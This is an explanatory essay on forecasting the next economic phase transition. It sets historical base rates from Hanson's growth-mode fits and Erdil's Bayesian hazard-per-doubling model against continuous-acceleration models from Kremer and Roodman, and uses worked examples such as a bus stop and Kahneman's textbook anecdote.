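# Forecasting the next economic phase transition: base rates from history against evidence about particular technologies

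## The question and two ways of answering it

An economic phase transition is a shift from one long period, in which world product (the total output of the human economy) doubles at a roughly steady rate, to another in which it doubles many times faster. These periods are called growth phases. There seem to have been two transitions so far, one from foraging to farming that began about ten thousand years ago, and one from farming to industry that began two to three centuries ago.

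The foraging and farming economies each gave way to one that grew much faster, and the industrial economy may do the same. The question is when that would happen and whether a particular technology, in most of the literature advanced AI, would cause it. One way to answer is to count how often and how soon such changes came in the past. Another is to study the technology and work out what it will do. These two methods can give dates that differ by centuries.

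### What would count as a transition

World product has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. A forecast of a transition needs a threshold well above that rate. Two convenient thresholds are 10% a year, which doubles world product in a little over seven years, and 30%, which doubles it in about two years and eight months. The growth has to be worldwide, since a single country can grow by 10% a year for years by adopting methods that richer countries already use. It also has to last, because recovery from a war or a pandemic can lift growth briefly. Even so, the 10% threshold is modest. It is about three times the present rate, whereas the economist Robin Hanson, in an essay reposted to a mailing list (Finney 2004, *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*), estimates that the economy grew about sixty times as fast under industry as under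 farming.

The choice of growth threshold matters less when the change is abrupt. Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the one to industry, starting from 6% growth in 2040. Growth reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043 and 50% in 2044, so the world crosses the 10% and 30% thresholds within a year of each other. On a slower path, the two crossings could be decades apart. Some forecasting questions are therefore about abruptness itself. *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, published by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports one entrant's estimate of a 50% chance that world product will double within a single year before it has ever doubled within four years.

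That entrant was Ege Erdil, whom *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, lists as a former researcher there. The podcast used a lower threshold for the United States alone, growth above 5% a year, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for reaching it as about 2055 to 2060.

These thresholds are deliberately defined without reference to any technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Because that definition concerns what a machine can do, somebody could build AGI while world product went on growing at 3%. The length of the lag is disputed. In the contest essay on abruptness, Erdil estimated about three months from the widespread deployment of advanced AI to a radical transformation of the world economy. Hanson had argued in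 earlier work, which Finney quotes, that the world economy is slow to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very high growth. Finney asked how Hanson could square this with his own forecast that some computer technology might do exactly that.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its economic effect. Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* describes it roughly as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. "AGI by 2040" and "transformative AI by 2040" are therefore different forecasts, because only the second requires a change of that size. A transition could also come from another source, and AGI could then be one of the products of the new phase.

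A major invention is not enough to start a new growth phase either. Hanson lists writing, the printing press, steam engines, electricity and radio among the innovations that arrived within a growth phase and did not raise its rate. On his account, such innovations are part of what keeps a phase growing. He singled out machines that could do almost all human tasks because labour takes about 70% of world income, while land and energy take small shares of what people spend. This argument is typical of one of the two methods, which reasons from the details of a particular technology.

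### The outside view and the inside view

The usual example of the difference is a textbook project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

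He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken another seven to ten years. Asked how this team compared, he rated it slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier, his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

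The written estimates came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the particular case, here the chapters already done and those still to write. Fox's answer supplied the outside view, a forecast based on how often or how soon similar things happened, without the details of the case. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, and their 40% failure rate was the base rate.

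Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast in the story "a fluke" and says that it should not count as evidence for the outside view. The base rate was one man's recollection, and it differs between tellings. An earlier version, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates the project to 1976 and gives an even chance of failure. It is more revealing that Fox knew the history of the other teams but did not connect it with his own forecast until somebody asked. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) treat this as a general habit. They argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic as a result.

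Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction before those labels existed. In *Intuitive Prediction*, they separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes the author, style and plot, while distributional information includes the sales of novels in general. They also explained why plans built from singular information run late. A building is finished on time only if deliveries arrive on schedule, workers don't strike, the weather holds and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%.

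Their remedy keeps both kinds of information and weights them by how predictable the outcome is. Suppose an editor's impression of a manuscript suggests it will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, the index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is therefore 60% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor who could do no better than guess should forecast 4,000 for every book. This method is hard to apply to economic transitions because nobody has a record of forecasting them from which to estimate the index.

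Kahneman and Tversky suggested that when cases look too different to compare, a forecaster should compare a different quantity. Development costs in unrelated industries have little in common, but the percentages by which projects overran their budgets can sensibly be compared. Measuring growth phases in doublings of world product applies the same idea, since their lengths in years differ so much. Yet Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that some forecasting problems are "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information available. One of their examples was the date of discovery of an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of the next phase transition could well be another such problem.

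### Hazard, prior and Bayes factor

Forecasters can learn about the next transition from past transitions and from the fact that the next one has not happened yet. How informative that second fact is depends on what they already know. Waiting at a bus stop illustrates this.

Suppose a traveller reaches a stop with no timetable, where buses come at random. The hazard is the chance that a bus comes in the next minute, given that none has come yet. If the traveller knows the hazard is always 10%, waiting twenty minutes without seeing a bus doesn't change the forecast. The chance of a bus in the next minute is still 10%, and the average remaining wait is still ten minutes.

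The traveller may not know how often buses come. The stop could be on a busy route, with a hazard of 10% a minute, or on a quiet one, with a hazard of one in sixty, and the traveller at first thinks the two equally likely. This starting distribution is the prior. It is a constant-hazard prior because it assumes that the hazard, though unknown, is the same in every minute. Twenty minutes then pass without a bus. The probability of such a wait is 12% on the busy route (0.9²⁰) and 71% on the quiet one. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of what the traveller observed under each hypothesis. Their ratio, about 5.9, is the Bayes factor in favour of the quiet route. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this factor gives odds of 5.9 to 1, or an 85% probability that the stop is on the quiet route.

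| Minutes without a bus | Bayes factor for the quiet route | Probability of the quiet route | Estimated hazard per minute | Chance of a bus in the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5.8% | 40% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 85% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 40 | 35 | 97% | 1.9% | 17% |

The true hazard stays the same throughout. The traveller's estimate of it falls, because every empty minute makes the quiet route more probable.

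This reasoning assumes that arrivals are random. If a bus came exactly every thirty minutes, each minute without one would raise the chance of a bus in the next. The reasoning also depends on the unit in which the forecaster assumes the hazard is constant. At the bus stop that unit is minutes, but for the economy it might be years, doublings of world product, researcher-years or computation. A period that is long in one of these units can be short in another.

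The same rule applies to evidence about this particular bus. After twenty minutes the traveller hears an engine around the corner. Suppose such a sound occurs in 60% of cases in which a bus arrives within ten minutes, and in 20% of cases in which none does. The Bayes factor is 3, and the chance of a bus within ten minutes rises from 23% to 47%. That is a large increase, but the bus is still slightly less likely than not to arrive in that time. To reach 90%, the traveller would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 31.

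Kahneman and Tversky were careful to distinguish the outside view from the prior and the inside view from the Bayes factor. Distributional data are a kind of information, whereas a prior is whatever the forecaster believed before the latest information came in. A traveller who hears the engine and then learns how often buses serve the stop should reach the same probability as one who learns these facts in the opposite order. In practice, forecasters mostly start from the base rate, if only because it is easier to judge honestly before they know the exciting details.

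### Two opposed theses

Erdil applied this reasoning to economic growth in another essay for the same contest, *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022). He argues that people forecasting transformative AI rely on the inside view and neglect the prior. They look at what AI systems can do and how fast they improve, but seldom ask how probable a transition within a few decades was before they had that evidence. According to Metaculus's summary, his preferred model has a median of about ten further doublings of world product before the next transition, and a forecast of faster growth within about twenty years would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6. Erdil argued that progress in AI, though impressive, was not evidence of that strength. Submissions to the contest closed in April 2022, so that judgment applies to the AI of that time, but his criticism of how people forecast does not depend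 on the state of AI then.

The opposite thesis is that two past cases are too few to justify discounting good evidence about a particular technology. A second traveller might have no idea how often buses come, treat every order of magnitude of the hazard as equally likely, and then see two buses arrive after waits that total forty minutes. With 90% probability the hazard now lies between 0.9% and 12% a minute, which means an average wait of between eight minutes and nearly two hours. Somebody who has studied the bus company should not defer to such a wide estimate. The historical evidence may be weaker still, because the traveller knows that both vehicles were buses, while farming and industry may have had quite different causes. If they did, they are hardly a reference class, and the next transition is one of Kahneman and Tversky's unique problems.

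The prior can still matter when the sample is tiny, because great uncertainty about the hazard does not make an early arrival likely. The second traveller doesn't know how often buses come, but he should still put the chance of one arriving in the next minute at only about 5%, and he would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 20 to reach even odds. Defenders of the opposite thesis can accept this and reply that good evidence, such as seeing the bus, easily provides a factor of 20. They can also reject the assumption of a constant hazard, since two waits are too few to tell whether buses arrive at random or on a timetable.

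## Does economic history show separate growth phases?

Counting past transitions makes sense only if growth happened in separate phases. Growth may instead have sped up more or less continuously for thousands of years, and a little more than usual with the rise of farming and industry. Economists have fitted both accounts to much the same estimates of world output, most of which they infer from guesses about population.

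### Estimating output from population

Direct estimates of world product cover only the last century or two. To estimate earlier output, the economic historian Brad DeLong used the fact that most people once lived close to subsistence, so extra output mostly fed extra people and population is a fair guide to production. DeLong (2026), in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, still describes 5000 BC to AD 1500 as a time when better technology led to more people rather than better lives.

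DeLong also allowed for small differences in income by assuming that, at low incomes, the population growth rate was linearly related to output per person. The two were closely correlated from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, according to Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington. Nobody can check whether the same was true thousands of years earlier, though the assumption matters little if incomes hardly varied. David Roodman, in an article for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates world product in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices by simply multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

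Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used DeLong's series for the period since 10,000 BC. For earlier times he substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, but the first 99% of the period rests on two of them. The researchers who proposed the figure of 10,000 could not reject exponential growth between two million BC and 10,000 BC, which is much weaker than finding that growth was exponential. Hanson kept revising the paper until December 2000, and the detailed results that follow come from the May 2000 version.

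The more recent population figures are uncertain too. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of six datasets, describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". One of the six is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who write, in a passage that Roodman quotes, that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong used this atlas for his population figures back to 10,000 BC.

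Such errors affect some estimates more than others. Erdil points out that the foraging phase may date back only to about 200,000 BC. If population still grew from 10,000 to several million, the phase and its doubling time would both be a tenth as long, but the number of doublings would stay the same. If the starting population were instead 100,000, there would be 3.3 fewer doublings, a reduction of more than a third.

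### Fitting separate phases

Hanson's simplest model is a sum of exponentials. Each term has its own starting size A and its own constant doubling time T:

world product = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

A term with a short doubling time can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, and then overtake the other terms within a few doublings. A growth phase is then a period when one term dominates.

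Hanson needed four terms to match the data, although he could make sense of only three. The extra one doubles every 58 years and falls between farming and industry. He suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from one phase to the next too abrupt. He therefore tried joining three phases with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

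C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old way of growing, and y is the contribution of the new way. The exponent a determines how sudden the change is. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, C equals the larger of x and y, so growth jumps from the old rate to the new one when y overtakes x.

The growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the growth rates of its old and new sectors, each weighted by the sector's size raised to an exponent. Hanson's best fit for the arrival of farming has an exponent of 2.4, so once farming was ten times as large as foraging, its weight was about 250 to 1 (10^2.4) and the transition was practically over. For industry the exponent is 0.094. At the same ratio of ten to one, industry's weight is only about 1.24 to 1, and growth is barely past halfway between the two rates. Hanson interprets this to mean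 that farming displaced foraging because they competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

| Model | Phase | Doubling time | Dominant from | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unexplained term | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |
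| CES | Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

For foraging and farming, the number of doublings is roughly the length of the phase divided by its doubling time. In the CES model, for example, farming dominates for about 6,900 years with a doubling time of 909 years, which gives 7.6 doublings. Erdil's calculations use 7.5 for farming and 8.9 for foraging, and the small differences between versions hardly matter. Foraging lasted hundreds of times longer than farming, yet both multiplied world product by a few hundred, which makes it tempting to forecast in doublings.

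The change in speed depends more on the model. In Hanson's later essay, growth becomes sixty times faster from farming to industry, which corresponds to a current doubling time of 15 years. With the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, it becomes more than 140 times faster.

Both models fit the data closely, with an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES form. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve of continuous acceleration, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But this comparison favors the phase models because they have more adjustable numbers. The sum has eight (four sizes and four doubling times), as does the CES form (three sizes, three doubling times and two exponents), while a hyperbola has two or three. A curve with eight adjustable numbers can follow several bends in 54 data points whether or not the bends mark real changes in how economies work.

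Oddly, the plain sum also treats the growth processes behind farming and industry as already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but too small to notice, as Roodman (2020) remarks in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In Hanson's more natural story, a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, people make more attempts to find a faster way of growing as the economy gets larger. Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, built a formal model in which societies switch between phases or collapse, with probabilities for each. The model can generate realistic histories, which shows that the idea of phases is coherent, though a continuous model may generate them too.

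### When the industrial phase would end

Hanson forecast the next transition by assuming that the current phase would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier phases, so each earlier phase gives one possible date for the transition. He also used the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about 16 times in 550 million years, although brain size is not obviously comparable with world product.

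| What Hanson counts | Unexplained term | Farming | Foraging | Animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: doublings of world product | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES: doublings of world product | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES: doublings of the phase's own term while it dominates | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The projected dates for the next transition run from 1963 to 2162, and the choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of model. In the CES model, industry had already doubled world product more times by 2000 than either earlier phase had, even though it did not become dominant until 2020. By that count, the next transition is overdue. If the count starts only when industry becomes dominant, 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each take 48 years, which moves the date to about 2067.

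Hanson estimated the speed of the next phase by the same method. The CES model gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he called a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate. That precision comes from the choice of model, because the sum model, which fits almost as well, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum model then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES model predicted 22-fold growth. The CES model's estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years with the full data to 6.4. But its date for the crossover from farming to industry moved from 2020 to 2060, even though industry was already well under way by 1900. Hanson concluded that the models estimate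 growth rates more reliably than dates. The test does not show whether the method could have predicted a transition before it began.

The record since 2000 also casts doubt on the growth rate. The old and new rates have equal weight at the crossover point, so the CES parameters imply that world product should have been growing by about 5.7% a year in 2020, on the way to nearly 12%. Actual growth has been 3% to 4% a year, depending on the measure. The agreement between two fits on a doubling time of about six years is therefore weak evidence that such growth was coming. Erdil thinks the formula is at fault because it treats the slow spread of industrialisation, from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe and then to Japan and elsewhere, as a slow transition.

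Hanson's estimates of when the next phase might begin changed over time. In the summer of 1998 he announced an early version of the work on a mailing list. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he said that a faster phase might arrive within about 50 years. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he used a different model, based on investment supply and demand, and suggested about 150 years. By May 2000 he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of the final version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

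### One long acceleration

The rival reading starts from the observation that larger economies have tended to grow faster. In symbols, if y is the size of the economy or the population, its growth rate is

s · yᴮ

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. With B equal to 1, every doubling in size also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

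In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke. The curve matched past population, but growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this pattern. He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. If population also rises to whatever level technology can feed, its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Kremer tested this by checking whether isolated societies that began with more people also advanced faster.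 Erdil objects that population size explains little about where growth took off, because industry began in Britain and the Netherlands and not in China, India or even France. This is a serious problem for comparisons between countries, but less so for a model of the whole world, because ideas can cross borders.

Kremer's mechanism can also explain why the acceleration stopped. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth argues that this change broke the feedback loop in the late nineteenth century. Capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. If that is right, the steady growth of the last 150 years doesn't refute hyperbolic growth in earlier times, but hyperbolic growth should not resume unless something replaces population in the feedback loop.

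In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, uses DeLong's figures to compare the size of the world economy with its doubling time. The group says its conclusions do not seem to depend on the population estimates from before 10,000 BC, which Hanson had complained about. This is an advantage for the acceleration reading, because its case can rest on the last twelve thousand years, while Hanson's foraging phase depends almost entirely on those earlier estimates.

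### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve leaves out random shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman built a model in which such shocks occur continuously and affect later growth. He fitted it to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long.

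Roodman then ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In one, growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had still not done so by AD 5000. Actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. He had estimated the model from that same history, so the apparently excellent fit is not an independent test of it.

Roodman also ran a harder test, in which he fitted the model to the data up to one date and calculated how probable the next figure was. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the faster growth before them. If the model were right, the percentiles should have been spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of each other. He took three high percentiles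 in a row as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles, because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

Output in the model, projected forward from 2019, reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman does not believe in infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could shoot up or collapse.

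The world economy has recently grown more slowly than the curve implies. Without random shocks, the time left until infinity is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year. It was growing by about 3%, which puts infinity 61 years away. If growth stays at 3%, the formula will keep giving 61 years, so the predicted date will move back by a year every year.

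### The dispute over British growth

In his essay on phase transitions, Erdil asked how a hyperbola could explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in output per person in Britain and the United States. Several readers who favoured continuous acceleration replied, and one argued that growth had not been so constant. British output per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew about twice as fast in the second century as in the first. A hyperbolic model would predict growth closer to four times as fast, and the critic accepted that the slowdown since about 1960 was awkward for the model. The slowdown is also a difficulty for Hanson's CES model.

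They also disagreed about how to judge a model. The critic was unimpressed by the accuracy of Hanson's fits because they had eight free parameters. The critic thought it would be fairer to fit both kinds of model to the data up to some year, score the probabilities each gave for growth over the next hundred years, and repeat this for other years in history. The critic's informal attempts at this had favoured the hyperbola. Erdil sketched a phase model with only five parameters but allowed that the hyperbola might still score better. He wanted to know how likely world product is to grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took, and he doubted that such a score would settle that. The critic replied that history contains at most one clear example of such growth, though Erdil counted two, and that the answer would depend heavily on the model's settings.

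Erdil thought the most damaging evidence was about when British growth began. Another critic cited estimates that the British economy grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. At the first rate, an economy doubles in about 116 years, whereas Hanson's farming economy took about 900. Britain was therefore growing several times faster than a typical farming economy long before it had factories. Recovery from the plague explains only part of this, because growth was still fast when measured from the peak before the plague. Growth was not steady after 1781 either. It was closer to 1% a year at that date and rose above 3% in the twentieth century.

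Erdil replied that the transition had probably begun in the first half of the seventeenth century and lasted until about the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Output per person seems to turn upwards in the mid-seventeenth century, which had helped convince him that there was a sharp break, but total output does not. He admitted that the Civil War might have distorted an otherwise smooth trend, and that the British figures were evidence for a smoother model. He said the picture was less clear than he had thought, but he still preferred to use phases for forecasting transitions.

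His concession weakens the case for a sharp boundary, but there is still a case for a transition. Between 1476 and the twentieth century, British growth rose from 0.6% to about 3% a year, and the world economy went from doubling in centuries to doubling in decades. A change that takes three hundred years in one country is slow by present standards, but three hundred years is only a third of the doubling time at Hanson's rate for farming. The economic historian Robert Allen's explanation allows for both gradual and sudden change. In his account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Growth came first from trade, and the machines later made that growth sustainable.

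### What the early figures can support

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that premodern population figures are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating between the rise of farming and the run-up to industry. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, his estimate of B had a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and values that would mean quite strong acceleration. Population figures are uncertain in places even for the first half of the twentieth century, and as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

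A defender of continuous acceleration replied with a calculation that does not need precise data. Suppose world population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before that. Starting from 4 million people, this gives 52 billion people in the year 1, more than six times today's population. Growth must therefore have been much slower on average in the earlier period, even if every figure is wrong by a factor of two. Garfinkel answered that a single unusually good stretch could produce the same result. The calculation rules out one constant rate since 10,000 BC but can't distinguish a steady acceleration from a few irregular bursts.

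Garfinkel also collected studies that infer past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. They suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, usually when intensive farming began there. If so, farming brought many local transitions, and a smooth world total could be an average of sudden changes. Farming certainly spread unevenly. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, the inhabitants of Abu Hureyra in Syria were cultivating cereals while almost everybody else was still hunting and gathering, and foraging societies survived across large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia until quite recently. But Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence was useless for deciding between the two readings, and he was unsure whether the studies had defined "intensive" farming independently of the population growth it was supposed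 to explain.

Garfinkel's main reason for taking phases seriously was that the sources of growth seem so different. Foragers may have owed much of their growth to human evolution, farmers to new land and better crops, and industrial societies to fossil fuels, organised research and mass education. His opponent found this convincing for farming, since farmed food can overtake foraged food, but thought the long list of causes weakened the case for industry. Many separate causes would be expected to arrive at different times and raise growth gradually, unless something made them arrive together. Garfinkel replied that historians do link these causes, and that they did change within a few centuries of one another.

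Each reading fits some periods better than others. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than Roodman's curve predicts and has been slower since 1990, while Britain between 1476 and 1781 is hard to place in either a farming or an industrial phase. For the period before about 1500, the data do not show which reading is right. Growth phases are therefore a reasonable simplification for forecasting, but a forecaster should not be confident that history contains exactly two transitions of the same kind.

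### What each reading means for the next transition

If history consists of phases, steady growth is normal within a phase and is little evidence that the present one will last. Erdil infers from past transitions that signs of a new one appear less than half a doubling of world product in advance, which today means about a decade. Hanson gives a more extreme illustration, in which the new phase has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041 (from 3% to 3.2%, for example), yet by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If growth does come in phases, the natural measure of time is the number of doublings of world product, and the next transition could come after one more or after ten.

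The acceleration reading implies a longer warning than the phases reading, because growth has to pass through every intermediate rate. Along Roodman's fitted curve, without the shocks, world growth would pass 10% a year around 2028 and 30% around 2040. A curve with the same B that starts from the actual growth rate of about 3% in 2026 would pass those thresholds around 2068 and 2080, if acceleration resumes immediately. Another 23 years of growth at 3% would count heavily against the acceleration reading, but it would fit the phases reading as one more doubling within the current phase.

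In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the choice between Hanson's phases and Roodman's curve makes little difference to whether explosive growth is plausible this century. He says both point to a dramatic acceleration by 2100, followed fairly soon by physical limits. He concedes that there is no strong reason for phases to follow a regular pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on them. Hanson and Roodman's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use many of the same population estimates and both assume that the past pattern continues.

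The pattern of successively faster growth phases may not continue. A commenter on the essay *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by around 6% a year in 1965 but only about 3.5% three doublings later. The commenter thinks such a fall is unprecedented and that the highest growth rates may already be behind us. Hanson allowed for this by making his forecast conditional on a faster phase being possible. His sample dates therefore indicate when the next transition would come if there is one, but not how likely it is.

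## Estimating the next transition from past phases

Hanson's sample dates for the next transition run from 1963 to 2162, but his method does not assign probabilities to them. In *Phase Transitions and AGI* on Metaculus, Erdil uses the same counts of doublings to get a probability for every date. He takes the growth phases as given and estimates how likely the industrial phase is to end within a certain number of further doublings of world product.

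### Erdil's calculation

Erdil assumes that the hazard per doubling is constant and has the same unknown value, λ, in every phase. The length of a phase, measured in doublings, then follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a phase lasts longer than D doublings is e^(−λD), and the probability density of its ending at D doublings is λe^(−λD). If λ is 0.1, for example, a phase has about a 90% chance of lasting longer than one doubling and a 37% chance of lasting longer than ten.

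He starts from the Jeffreys prior for λ, a standard choice for an unknown rate and the same prior the second traveller at the bus stop used. Here it is proportional to 1/λ. Its total weight is infinite, so it yields no forecast until at least one phase has ended.

Two phases have. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, by Hanson's count, and industry has lasted about 10 so far. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of each gives

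(1/λ) × λe^(−8.9λ) × λe^(−7.5λ) × e^(−10λ) = λe^(−26.4λ)

Foraging and farming each contribute a factor of λ because they ended, while industry, which has not ended, contributes only the probability of lasting ten doublings. The result has the shape of a gamma distribution, Gamma(2, 26.4), where 2 is the number of transitions and 26.4 is the total number of doublings up to the present. Its average is 2/26.4, or about 7.6% per doubling.

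The forecast is the survival probability e^(−λt), averaged over this distribution. The only integral needed is that of λe^(−cλ) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/c². Dividing the result for c = 26.4 + t by the result for c = 26.4 gives

P(no transition in the next t doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + t))²

For two doublings, the chance of no transition is (26.4/28.4)² = 0.864, so the chance of a transition is 13.6%. Erdil used a simulation instead of a formula and reports about 14%. The other figures in the table come from the formula, not his essay.

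| Further doublings | Years at 3% growth | Chance of a transition by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 23 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 47 | 14% |
| 5 | 117 | 29% |
| 10 | 234 | 47% |
| 10.9 | 256 | 50% |
| 20 | 469 | 68% |

If Erdil is right that signs of a transition appear less than half a doubling in advance, the first row gives the base rate for a transition close enough that signs of it could already be visible. The median is around the year 2280, more than two centuries later than Roodman's. A reader of Erdil's essay asked why anyone should prefer a model of random phase changes to a fitted curve that puts the break around mid-century.

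Changing the rough inputs to Erdil's model has little effect on its estimate. If the foraging population started at 100,000 instead of 10,000, foraging lasted only 5.6 doublings, and the chance of a transition within two doublings rises from 14% to 15%. Ten doublings is probably too many for the industrial phase. Erdil dates the phase to about 200 years, so the economy would have had to double every 20 years from the start, and nineteenth-century growth was slower than that. Using seven doublings instead of ten also gives 15%.

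### Where a median of seven comes from

Later in the essay, Erdil uses a hazard of around 10% per doubling, which gives a median of about 7 further doublings instead of 11. He calls the 10% a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value of λ that makes the record most probable. For two endings in 26.4 doublings, that value is 7.6%, so 10% is a generous rounding. A hazard known to be exactly 7.6% would give a median of 9.1 doublings, so treating the hazard as known accounts for about half the gap between 11 and 7.

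The other half comes from not knowing λ. The record is compatible with hazards well below and well above 7.6%, but low hazards lengthen the wait more than high ones shorten it. If the hazard is 4%, the median wait is 17 doublings, and if it is 12%, the median wait is 6. Averaging over the whole distribution of λ raises the median from 9.1 to 10.9 doublings.

It is also easy to reach a median of seven doublings by mistake, if a forecaster estimates λ from foraging and farming alone and then applies it from today onwards. That would be right only if the hazard were already known. Leaving out the ten doublings that industry has lasted so far replaces 26.4 with 16.4 in the formula, which raises the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 21% and lowers the median to 6.8.

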